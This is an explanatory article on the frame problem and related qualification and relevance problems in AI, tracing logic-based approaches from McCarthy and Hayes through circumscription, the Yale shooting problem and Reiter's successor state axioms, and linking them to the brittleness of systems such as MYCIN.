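# The frame problem and the brittleness of AI systems when background assumptions fail

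## What is the frame problem, and what does it have to do with brittle AI?

The frame problem, in artificial intelligence and philosophy, is the problem of how a reasoner keeps up with a changing world. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, pioneers of logic-based AI, posed it in 1969, when they wanted to describe in logic what an action changes without also writing down everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how any thinker applies the right knowledge to a situation without going through everything it knows. Most AI systems today learn from data instead of reasoning from written axioms, but they too can fail abruptly when a background assumption stops being true. People disagree about whether the frame problem explains these failures, and the dispute is harder to settle because they use the term to mean several different things.

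### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known introduction to the subject is a fable by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot named R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key, works out that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but never infers that moving the wagon will move the bomb. AI researchers call the difficulty of representing an action's indirect effects the ramification problem.

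The designers' next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It comes up with the same plan and starts deducing. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb explodes. Its conclusions are all true, but it has no way to skip the useless ones.

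So the designers build R2D1, which tags each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and has to put each one on a list of things to ignore. The bomb goes off again. R2D1 has to derive and inspect an implication before it can dismiss it, so the tagging only adds work. Dennett concludes that the designers need a system that works with a well-chosen part of its knowledge, "but not chosen by exhaustive consideration".

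### Three problems under one name

The logical frame problem is the one McCarthy and Hayes had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the result is obviously a blue object in the garden. But in classical logic, the rules only imply that the object is in the garden, not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that the move changed its colour. Extra rules called frame axioms can fix this by stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. However, most actions leave most properties unchanged, so the number of frame axioms comes close to the number of actions times the number of properties. A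 program with 100 kinds of action and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000 of them.

McCarthy pointed out in an abstract for *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) that people are not conscious of large numbers of facts about what an action leaves unchanged, and leave them out when telling each other what the action does. Logicians have since found ways to state a single default rule that things stay as they were unless something changes them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical problem as more or less solved.

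Even with good formulas, there is still the computational problem of updating a large store of beliefs without examining all of it. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon resting in it, but the temperature of the room and the location of the teapot haven't changed. A simple robot could check its whole database after each action, but a robot with anything like human knowledge would have to check a vast number of entries every time it turned a motor. In 1987, the AI researcher Drew McDermott named the usual remedy the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to change the entries that the action obviously affects and leave the rest alone. This is fast, but the robot may fail to record that the spoon has moved.

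The spoon example raises the relevance problem, which is how the robot could ever tell that it had revised everything that needed revising. Telling it to consider only what is relevant does not help much, because relevance depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters instead. Hubert Dreyfus argued that any attempt to write down what is relevant in each context leads to a regress of contexts, and Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty went as deep as rationality itself. *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (Samuels, 2010) treats "relevance problems" as a family closely associated with the frame problem but not identical to it.

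Dennett distinguished this wider problem from the older problem of induction, which asks what past experience entitles us to believe about the future. He imagines that R1D1 has perfect knowledge. It knows that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. It still has to find that last fact among all the others before the bomb goes off. James Fetzer disagreed with the distinction, arguing in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as highly controversial. The distinction matters for trained systems, which can go wrong because they never learned a fact or because they learned it and failed to use it. On Dennett's view, only the second kind of failure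 belongs to the frame problem.

### The quarrel over the name

Dennett knew he was borrowing the term "frame problem," and he apologized to its two inventors for applying it to the broad problem, which Hayes had called "the whole pudding" in correspondence with him. He reasoned that if solving the narrow problem only moves a deeper difficulty to another part of the broad one, then perhaps the deeper difficulty deserves the name.

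McCarthy liked most of the essay but objected to this. In a note to himself, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow problem and giving the general one a more descriptive name. He favoured McDermott's phrase, "the prediction problem". He thought the narrow problem was already essentially solved by non-monotonic reasoning, a kind of logic in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. His own term came from the coordinate frames of geometry, where one coordinate can change while the others keep their values. By his 1987 draft of *The Frame Problem Today*, he was wondering whether "persistence problem" might be better.

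The narrow usage did not become standard. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, noted various reinterpretations and called Fodor's "the loosest and grandest" of them. The term is still used inconsistently in work on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, credits McCarthy and Hayes with the problem of picking out relevant information in a complex environment. In Oka's test, a model has to guide someone to a library through a city where ten things are happening at once, including a broken-down car, free ice cream and an apartment building that might collapse. Several commercial models scored consistently well on Oka's own rubric. *ProRAC* (2025), which presents a method for getting language models to reason about actions, uses the term in its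 narrow sense and finds that the models' typical errors still fall under the frame problem and related problems.

The two results are compatible, even though one could suggest that language models have solved the frame problem and the other that they have not. Choosing sensible considerations for a walk to the library is a different task from tracking what stays the same through a sequence of actions, and success at one is weak evidence about the other.

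### Background assumptions, brittleness and distribution shift

A background assumption is an unstated condition that a judgement or a system depends on, and it often has no representation anywhere in the system. A driver starting a car, for example, counts on fuel in the tank, charge in the battery and a working starter. *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework* (2022) uses this example to point out that the list of things that might go wrong may be too long to write, and that nobody runs through it before turning the key. McCarthy also named the qualification problem, which is the impossibility of listing every condition that must hold for an action to work.

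A system is brittle if it performs well in expected conditions but fails abruptly, often without warning, just outside them. It is like a tourist who has memorised how to order a coffee in Hungarian but can't answer when the waiter asks a question.

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. In its intended use, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in the field. But if told that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria,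 but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness and death, so it could not detect that the treatment was too slow. Its advice relied on the unstated assumption that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. The stock example is a turkey that is fed every morning and grows more confident each time that it will be fed again, so it is most confident just before it is slaughtered for the holiday. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) pairs this with a more practical example, a clinical model trained to predict outcomes from one group of patients. When the hospital's catchment area changes, or doctors start diagnosing differently, the model is applied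 to patients whose illness is more or less severe than before. Its predictions get worse, and calibration checks on the original group could not have revealed the problem.

It seems better to keep brittleness separate from distribution shift, because shift is a difference between two sets of data, while brittleness is a way a system behaves. A model may perform well despite a large shift, and MYCIN, whose knowledge people wrote as rules, was brittle without having a training distribution. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines brittleness as the degradation that occurs when inputs depart from the training distribution, and sorts these departures into kinds. That definition makes it true by stipulation that shift brings out brittleness, so it is a poor starting point for investigating causes.

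### The argument that connects them

People have suspected for at least forty years that the frame problem and brittleness are connected. In a 1985 note on Dennett, McCarthy observed that the programs of the day worked, when they did, because someone had debugged the particular collection of facts inside them. If more true facts were added, a program that had drawn only true conclusions might begin to draw false ones. He said this was known in AI folklore as "brittleness".

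Fauriat offers a general version for the age of machine learning. Every inference rests on a finite specification of conditions, and what lies outside it "does not appear as wider error bars; it does not appear at all". Distribution shift, on this account, is just the practitioners' name for the same fact. The paper is a review, without new experiments, and Fauriat discloses that a language model generated its prose, so it serves better as a clear statement of the position than as evidence for it. Put as briefly as possible, the argument goes like this:

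1. Competent judgement relies on a vast background that nobody states.
2. Nobody can list that background in full.
3. An AI system therefore depends on assumptions that it does not represent as assumptions.
4. So when one of those assumptions fails, the system carries on as before and goes wrong.

This argument draws on the relevance problem and the qualification problem, not on frame axioms, so a complete solution to the logical frame problem would not affect it.

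Premise 1 began as a philosophical claim. Dennett argues for it by asking what anyone must know to make a turkey sandwich at midnight and pour a beer. They must know, for example, that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread the mayonnaise. "We know trillions of things," he writes, and one of them is that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives on contact. He reaches this conclusion without experiments, by working out what information the task requires of any agent, human or robot. Psychologists can investigate empirically how much people rely on such background knowledge and when it leads them to make mistakes.

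Premise 2 is the philosophical claim that a complete list is impossible. A long record of incomplete lists would not prove this, so the premise needs an argument for why every list must leave something out.

Premise 3 is partly philosophical and partly empirical. The word "therefore" assumes that no system can represent what nobody can list, which is a philosophical claim. The claim has a natural interpretation for a program like MYCIN, whose programmers had to write in every fact. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, without anyone writing the facts down, and philosophers disagree about whether the frame problem arises for such systems at all. Whether a particular trained model represents a particular condition is a further, empirical question, which researchers can try to answer by testing the model or examining its internal workings.

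Premise 4 is entirely empirical. When an assumption fails, a system might carry on regardless, stop, ask for help or change its plan, and the only way to find out which is to break the assumption and watch. Dennett suggested testing a robot that makes midnight snacks in this way, by gluing the beer glass to the shelf and seeing whether the robot is surprised.

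## How did logic-based AI come to represent what an action leaves unchanged?

Between 1969 and the early 1990s, AI researchers tried to state in logic that things stay as they are unless something changes them. People rely on this assumption without noticing it, but it proved hard to formalize. One promising solution failed on a story with only three actions, including waiting.

### A blue box in the garden

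Much of this work used the situation calculus, a notation McCarthy introduced in the 1960s. It describes the world as a series of situations, with actions leading from one to the next. A fluent is a property that can be true in one situation and false in another, such as the colour or position of a box. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, write S0 for the starting situation and do(a, s) for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.

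Take the earlier example of a red object in the house, here a box, that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. The starting facts are Colour(Box, Red, S0) and Position(Box, House, S0). Two effect axioms describe the actions:

- Colour(x, c, do(paint(x, c), s)): after someone paints object x with colour c, x has colour c.
- Position(x, p, do(move(x, p), s)): after someone moves object x to place p, x is at p.

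Let S1 be the situation after the painting and S2 the situation after the move. The first axiom implies that the box is blue in S1, and the second that it is in the garden in S2, but it doesn't follow that the box is still blue in S2. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it holds in every model of the axioms, meaning every possible world in which they are all true. (These are not trained AI models.) In one such world, paint falls off any box that someone moves. Both axioms are true there, because painting a box still turns it blue and moving it still puts it in the garden, but the box isn't blue in S2.

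Frame axioms rule this world out. In the formulas below, the arrow means "if ... then":

- Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, do(move(x, p), s))
- Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, do(paint(x, c), s))

The first axiom lets us infer that an object that is blue in S1 is still blue in S2. The problem is that a world with 100 kinds of action and 200 fluents needs close to 20,000 such axioms. Brachman and Levesque put the number about twice as high, because false fluents also need axioms to keep them false. They note that an object's colour doesn't change when someone opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new Prime Minister of Canada, and someone would have to write an axiom for each of these actions.

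McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem while trying to prove that a person could make a telephone call. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, recounts that they wrote axioms for looking up a number and dialling it, but could not prove that the plan would work because the axioms did not rule out that looking up the number would make the telephone disappear. So they added frame axioms, which stated that looking up a number leaves the caller's possessions in existence and the person being called where they were. Frame axioms are numerous, and they are also often false. Schubert objects that these ones are not even plausible in a world with more than one agent, since the person being called may well go out while the caller is looking up the number.

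### STRIPS and the copied description

In *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, Raphael (1970), who worked at the research institute SRI, sketched the approaches people were pursuing and invited readers to suggest improvements, but had no solution to offer. Soon afterwards, researchers at SRI built STRIPS, a planning program that avoids the problem by handling persistence outside the logic.

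STRIPS keeps a list of facts that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts to delete, and a list of facts to add. Painting the box blue deletes the fact that it is red and adds the fact that it is blue. The program copies everything else into the description of the next situation, so moving the box leaves "the box is blue" on the list without any axiom about how moving affects colour. McDermott later named this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

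The copying procedure is quick and needs no frame axioms, but it assumes that an action changes nothing beyond its specified effects. Because this assumption is built into the procedure and not stated as a premise, researchers cannot use the logic to check when it is justified. Those who wanted to reason about actions as well as produce plans still needed a way to state the law of inertia, the default assumption that a property stays the same unless something is known to change it.

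### Why classical logic cannot state the law of inertia

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. This suits mathematics, where a proof must cover every contingency, better than it suits everyday planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of a traveller planning how to get to the airport, who can reasonably ignore earthquakes and meteor strikes but should reconsider the plan after hearing news of an earthquake.

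The law of inertia has the same character. Suppose a designer writes an axiom that moving an object never changes its colour, and later thinks of moving an object into a pot of paint. An axiom for the paint pot would contradict the first one, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The designer could add "unless the destination is a pot of paint" to the original axiom, but other exceptions will turn up, possibly without end (this is the qualification problem again). The law avoids the list with the words "unless something is known to change it". The conclusion then depends on the absence of information, so it must be possible to withdraw it when new information arrives, which a monotonic logic doesn't allow.

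In 1974, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky criticised logic on these grounds among others, and several logicians took the criticism as a challenge. In 1980, McCarthy and Reiter each published a non-monotonic logic, and McDermott published another with Jon Doyle. McCarthy's was called circumscription, and a few years later he applied it to the frame problem.

His idea was to treat change as abnormal. A single axiom covers every fluent f and every action a:

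- If f holds in s and Ab(f, a, s) is false, then f holds in do(a, s).

Ab(f, a, s) means that f is abnormal with respect to doing a in s. The axiom is an ordinary classical statement, but it is useless by itself because nothing yet shows that any fluent is normal. Circumscription fills this gap by keeping only the minimal models, which contain no more abnormality than the axioms require. A conclusion follows if it is true in all of them. One model is less abnormal than another only if its set of abnormal cases is a proper subset of the other's.

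For the box, the designer adds that painting is abnormal with respect to an object's colour, and moving with respect to its position. No axiom makes moving abnormal with respect to colour, so no minimal model includes that abnormality, and the box in the garden stays blue. If the designer later adds that moving an object into a pot of paint is abnormal with respect to its colour, it no longer follows that the colour stays the same in that case, and no contradiction arises. One general axiom with a short list of exceptions replaces thousands of frame axioms.

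### The Yale shooting problem

The method was attractive, and many people assumed that something like it would work. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried it on a small example, which became known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. The victim is called Fred in most retellings, and in some of them he is a turkey. There are four axioms, which the two also use in their 1987 article, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*:

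1. Fred is alive in S0.
2. Whenever someone loads the gun, it is loaded afterwards.
3. If the gun is loaded in s, then shooting in s kills Fred, and Alive is abnormal with respect to shooting in s.
4. Any fluent that is not abnormal with respect to an action persists through it (the law of inertia above).

Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. There is no axiom about waiting, because waiting isn't supposed to change anything. Everyone who hears the story expects Fred to die.

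Hanks and McDermott first work forwards in time, assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms force it to be. Loading leaves Fred alive and the gun loaded. Nothing forces an abnormality during the wait, so both facts still hold when it ends. Axiom 3 then makes Alive abnormal with respect to the shot, and Fred dies. This is the intended model, and it contains one abnormality.

Another model satisfies the axioms. In it, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, so Loaded is abnormal with respect to waiting. Axiom 3 covers only a loaded gun, so it does not apply to the shot. Alive need not be abnormal, and Fred survives by the law of inertia. This model also contains one abnormality.

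| | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred dead | Alive, with respect to shooting in S2 |
| Unintended model | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded | Fred alive | Loaded, with respect to waiting in S1 |

Both models are minimal. Each has one abnormality along this sequence, and no model can have none, because the gun would then still be loaded at the time of the shot and axiom 3 would create an abnormality. Neither model is preferred to the other, since neither set of abnormal cases contains the other, and counting the cases would give a tie. Circumscription supports only what is true in both models, so it cannot establish that Fred is dead.

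People reject the second model at once because nothing in the story unloads the gun. But minimality does not depend on causes or the order of events, so a model can still be minimal if an unexplained change during the wait prevents an expected change later. This could not happen in the box example, because painting a box changes its colour whatever else is true. Most actions are more like shooting, which kills only if the gun is loaded. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* recounts that McCarthy's own test case, a world of blocks that can be moved and painted, also turned out to have unintended minimal models.

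Hanks and McDermott got the same result in Reiter's default logic and in the logic McDermott helped to invent. They concluded that the logics were "inherently incapable of representing this kind of default reasoning". Later work showed that this conclusion was too strong, but the example established that "change as little as possible" is not an adequate statement of the law of inertia.

### Listing the causes of change

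The paper drew a large number of replies. Many kept default reasoning but changed what it minimised, for instance by minimising changes without a cause. Andrew Haas, Schubert and Reiter instead went back to classical logic and asked which actions could bring about a given change.

Schubert imagines a room whose only possible agents are a man, a robot and a cat. The man walks across the room, while the robot picks up a box with the cat in it and carries it somewhere else. The doormat hasn't changed colour, because it could only have done so if the man or the robot had painted or dyed it, and neither did. This argument uses what Schubert calls an explanation closure axiom, rather than a frame axiom about walking or carrying. An explanation closure axiom lists every action that can produce a certain kind of change, so if none of those actions took place, the change didn't either.

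Reiter combined these closure axioms with the effect axioms in 1991. For each fluent F, the designer collects all the ways in which an action can make F true into one condition, γ⁺, and all the ways in which an action can make it false into another, γ⁻. A single successor state axiom then covers the fluent:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the colour of an object, the axiom is:

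Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))

So x has colour c after an action if the action was painting x with c, or if x already had that colour and the action was not painting it a different one. The last action, move(Box, Garden), is not painting, so the box is blue in the garden (S2) if and only if it was blue in S1. The action before that, paint(Box, Blue), made it blue in S1, so it is also blue in S2. The same axiom implies that the box is no longer red. The original effect axioms did not imply this, because they allowed a box to be red and blue at once.

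The axiom for position has the same shape, with move in place of paint. Each fluent needs one successor state axiom, so 200 axioms cover both the changes and the non-changes for 200 fluents. The method requires little more than a precondition axiom for each of the 100 actions and the assumption that actions with different names are different actions. Without that assumption, the system could not rule out that moving the box is a way of painting it. The length of each successor state axiom depends on how many actions affect that fluent, which is usually a small number, so the reduction doesn't come from writing a few enormous formulas, as Brachman and Levesque point out.

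The Yale shooting problem also disappears. Loading is the only action in the story that affects whether the gun is loaded, so the designer has nothing to put in γ⁻ for Loaded. The gun is therefore still loaded after the wait, and Fred dies in every model.

### The completeness assumption

This depends on what Brachman and Levesque call the completeness assumption, that the effect axioms cover every condition under which an action changes the fluent. The successor state axiom incorporates this assumption, so a false fluent becomes true only if γ⁺ holds, and a true fluent becomes false only if γ⁻ holds. The second condition rules out paint falling off a box when someone moves it, because γ⁻ for colour does not include moving.

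The assumption that the list of causes is complete can be false. If the designer didn't think of the paint pot and someone moves the blue box into a pot of green paint, the axiom for colour implies, without qualification, that the box is still blue. Adding a new effect axiom for the pot would contradict the old successor state axiom, by which only painting can turn a box green, so someone has to rewrite γ⁺ and γ⁻ instead. Reiter's logic is monotonic, which is possible because the designer makes the revisable assumption before the reasoning starts.

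The assumption concerns only causes, so other facts can remain unknown. In Schubert's example, a robot drops an object that may or may not be fragile. Given that only dropping can break things, and that a fragile object breaks when the robot drops it, the theory leaves open whether this object is now broken, which seems right. A method that minimises abnormality would conclude that the object did not break and therefore was not fragile, although there was no reason to believe this.

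Indirect effects make the list of causes harder to draw up. For example, a suitcase might have two locks and be open exactly when both locks are open. Opening the left lock then also opens the suitcase if the right lock is already open. The designer has to work out this effect and include it in γ⁺ for the suitcase, which is easy with two locks but much harder with a large machine.

### Default logic and the event calculus

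Reiter had proposed a different solution in 1980, as part of his default logic. His frame default lets us conclude that a fluent still holds after an action if it held before and it is consistent to assume that it still holds. Nobody tested the rule on a particular domain for years, and after the Yale shooting problem many people assumed that it had failed. But Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott's default-logic version used a rule that minimises abnormality, which is McCarthy's idea in a different notation, instead of the frame default.

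Logic programming helped revive the frame default. In 1987, researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog, which treats a statement as false if it fails to prove it, already partially implemented default logic. This encouraged people to write the effects of actions as one-way rules instead of implications. From the implication "if the gun is loaded, the shot kills Fred" and the default assumption that Fred survives, one can reason backwards to the conclusion that the gun was not loaded, which produces the unintended ending. A one-way rule from a loaded gun to a dead Fred does not permit this step, so only the intended ending remains.

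By 2001, engineers had used a version of the frame default in the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle's control system could still manoeuvre the craft after several of its parts had malfunctioned. According to Lifschitz, the frame default was preferable to explanation closure here because it can accommodate indirect effects, while extending explanation closure to them is not straightforward. Flipping a switch, for example, directly changes only the state of the switch, and any other changes follow from rules about how the system works.

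The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, replaces situations with a timeline. Events start and stop fluents, and a fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event has stopped it since. If someone paints the box blue at noon and moves it at one o'clock, it is still blue at two, because no event since noon has stopped it being blue. The event calculus still relies on an assumption of completeness, namely that the timeline includes every event that matters.

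### How far the problem is solved

These methods remove the need to write thousands of frame axioms, but they don't necessarily make reasoning fast. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, grants that successor state axioms solve the representational side of the problem but distinguishes it from an "inferential" side. To describe a new situation in full, a program with 200 fluents has to apply 200 axioms after every action, even if the action changed only one fluent. Thielscher's fluent calculus instead uses axioms that update the state as a whole. STRIPS had taken a similar shortcut by copying the old description and changing a few entries. It lacked a logical justification for doing so, but Schubert had already shown that the shortcut is sound given suitable closure axioms.

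Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem, calls the narrow problem "more-or-less solved", meaning that several solutions now exist that are adequate for logic-based AI. He does not mean that one formula covers every case. A full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and Reiter's simple version assumes that every action has a definite outcome. Lifschitz considers the frame default "fully exonerated" by 2001. The Space Shuttle program is good evidence for this, since it applied the default to a complicated real device, although engineers had already specified the device's parts and switches.

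The solutions presuppose a good deal of work by the designer, who must first choose the fluents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI describes these as a small set of features that the designer considers important, chosen much as a statistician chooses variables. Its author knows of no systematic account of how to choose them. Fodor argued that the law of inertia is plausible only for some choices of fluents. If the designer has no fluent for whether the paint is dry, no axiom can make the theory imply that the box is sticky.

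Someone must also list everything that can change each fluent. Schubert thought this might be the ultimate limit of his approach, because there is no uniform method for deciding which agents can affect which fluents. A shopper can expect $20 to stay in a wallet in their pocket until the end of the trip, but not on the shop counter, where other people can take it. The law of inertia is the same in both cases, so a program will account for the difference only if its designer has included other people among the causes of change.

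## Can the exceptions to a rule be listed in advance?

The exceptions to a rule in a puzzle can often be listed in advance, because whoever sets the puzzle decides what counts. But there are good reasons to think that most rules about the everyday world will never have a complete list of exceptions. This is called the qualification problem. It was first a problem for logicians, but it also explains much of what was wrong with the first programs that people called brittle. It may also be why Cyc, a long project to overcome brittleness by writing down common sense, achieved less than its builders hoped.

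### The rowboat

A program that plans journeys might have a rule that people can cross a river in a boat. McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), points out that if the boat is a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and must fit each other. A designer can add these conditions to the rule, but someone will always think of another, such as a leak, and the rule soon becomes almost impossible to apply. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), McCarthy had imagined a critic who wants the rule for a diesel boat to exclude the case where a passing hawk drops a cow turd on the exhaust stack.

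The exceptions to a rule cannot be listed in advance, because there are too many to write down and nobody knows beforehand what they all are. Checking every item on such a list would also be hopeless. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, discusses a car that will not start because there is a potato in the tail pipe. A driver who checks the tail pipe first still can't be sure that nobody blocks it while they walk to the driver's seat.

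A condition general enough to cover everything, such as "nothing is wrong with the boat", can complete the list, but it doesn't specify what the program should check. McCarthy concedes that, taken literally, the rule then means only that a boat is usable unless it isn't.

One premise of the argument connecting the frame problem to brittleness is that nobody can list the whole background of a competent judgement. McCarthy's rowboat example supports this premise but does not prove it. He challenges the reader to write a list of conditions that a listener cannot add to. So far, listeners have always found something to add when the subject was boats or cars, but they would fail with chess, where the rules settle what can happen.

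The qualification problem describes failing background assumptions more directly than the logical frame problem does. The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged, given that the action succeeds. Suppose a program that has solved the frame problem perfectly plans to row two people across a river in a boat without oars. It will correctly infer that they are still wearing the same hats, but it will also infer that they are on the far bank, which is false because the boat can't be rowed. The program was wrong about a condition for rowing, and such conditions are background assumptions.

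McCarthy suspected in 1977 that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, though he added that nobody had fully worked out the reduction. His suspicion is plausible, since "things stay as they are" is a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions.

### Rules that hold unless something prevents them

McCarthy proposed leaving the list of exceptions open. The rule becomes "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it". The program then conjectures that nothing does, using circumscription, his method of assuming no more abnormality than the facts require. It doesn't have to prove that there are oars. If the fact that the boat leaks is added later, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat can be used.

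People seem to rely on a similar convention when they talk. *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of McCarthy's 1984 lecture on expert systems, gives the example of a customer who orders a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, a judge will let the customer refuse to pay, even though the customer never said that the bird could fly. But if the builder includes a top and the customer complains that it was a waste because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder. The customer can leave the normal case unstated but has to mention the exception.

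McCarthy shows what happens without this convention by posing a puzzle to someone he calls an "inventive dunce". Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The dunce suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. When he is told that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, he replies that it doesn't rule one out either. When bridges are excluded, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Finally he hears the official solution and objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

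By the conventions of a puzzle, the solver can conclude that there is no bridge if none is mentioned. On a real riverbank, McCarthy says, one would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis, and it would be sensible to look upstream for one.

An alternative is to give each exception a small probability. McCarthy objects that people settle on the normal interpretation before they have thought of sea monsters, so there is nothing yet to assign a probability to. Reserving some probability for "something else" has the same weakness as "nothing is wrong with the boat".

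With the default rule, the designer doesn't have to make every exception a condition to check beforehand, but the system must still recognise an exception when one occurs. In McCarthy's worked example, a program must move one block onto another and has a list of three kinds of obstacle: one of the objects isn't a block, one of them has something on top of it, or the block to be moved is too heavy. It conjectures that there are no other obstacles, checks for these three, and makes the move. Suppose that someone has glued the block to the table. The program may have no information about the glue. It may have that information but no rule connecting glue with being hard to move. Or it may have both and fail to combine them when it plans the move, which is the relevance problem again. In each case it tries to move the block anyway.

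McCarthy acknowledged that whether the conjecture is true depends on how well the program has searched for relevant statements. He wrote that the program will also need rules of thumb, specific to its subject, for deciding when to make such conjectures and when to take them back.

Thielscher found that the method can fail even if the program has all the relevant facts. Suppose someone puts a potato in the tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. The program should conclude that the engine won't start. But if it simply minimises the number of obstacles, it can also conclude that something prevented the person from inserting the potato and that the engine starts. Both outcomes involve one obstacle, so, as in the Yale shooting problem, minimisation doesn't favour the sensible one.

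Thielscher's remedy is to treat "something prevents the engine from starting" as a fluent. By default it is initially false, but an action can make it true, so the potato counts as a cause of the failure instead of an unexplained abnormality. He also allows for "miraculous disqualifications", where the engine won't start although the driver has ruled out every cause they can imagine. The logic permits this explanation only as a last resort. A program that uses this logic can register that its knowledge is incomplete, but only after observing the failure.

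### Adding an exception later

If nobody can list the exceptions in advance, being able to add them easily when they turn up would help. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) defines the title phrase as the ability of a person or program to accept changes to its representation of a subject without starting over. His test is the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and about 20 variants.

The standard way to program the puzzle, due to Saul Amarel, uses three digits for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 32 combinations, so a student can easily write a program that searches them and finds a solution with 11 crossings.

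One variant of the puzzle puts an oar on each bank and says that one person can row with a single oar but two people need both. Anyone who hears this can start on the new puzzle at once. Amarel's version has no digit for oars, so someone has to redesign the states and rewrite the moves. Even changing the numbers to four missionaries and four cannibals, which takes one sentence in English, requires someone to find the right 3s in the formulas and replace them. In another variant, one of the missionaries is Jesus, and people infer that he can walk across and doesn't need a seat. A programmer can get the same result by altering the formula that limits the boat to two passengers, which McCarthy calls "education by brain surgery", but only if they know how that formula is written.

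Reiter's successor state axioms also do badly on this test, because adding a newly discovered cause of change, such as the pot of paint, requires rewriting an axiom. Default rules do better, because "a boat without oars cannot be rowed" is just one more sentence, provided someone adds it before the program starts reasoning. McCarthy judged solutions to the qualification problem partly by whether they could absorb new preconditions. He had not met this criterion himself, because he did not know how to write a version of the puzzle in the situation calculus that would tolerate even most of his variants. He thought researchers with other approaches to AI would face the problem too, and that "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet".

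Elaboration tolerance makes repairs easy, but someone still has to notice that one is needed. Users of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s had to do this themselves.

### MYCIN and the doctor's common sense

MYCIN, the program that recommended two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera, consisted of rules that each gave an action to perform when the facts about a patient matched a pattern. According to *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of McCarthy's 1984 lecture, the doctors who supplied its medical knowledge had considered how the treatments affect patients. But the program contained only the resulting recommendations and no model of the effects, so it could not predict what would happen if a patient took penicillin, or when the patient could go home.

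MYCIN's cholera rule was correct about the bacteria, but it had the unstated condition that the patient would live long enough to benefit. The damaged intestines lose fluid while the drug is working, and MYCIN could not represent both processes at once. McCarthy considered representing simultaneous processes a major unsolved problem for AI in general. A programmer could have added a rule about replacing fluids in cholera cases, but the program would have been no better at detecting other treatments that worked too slowly.

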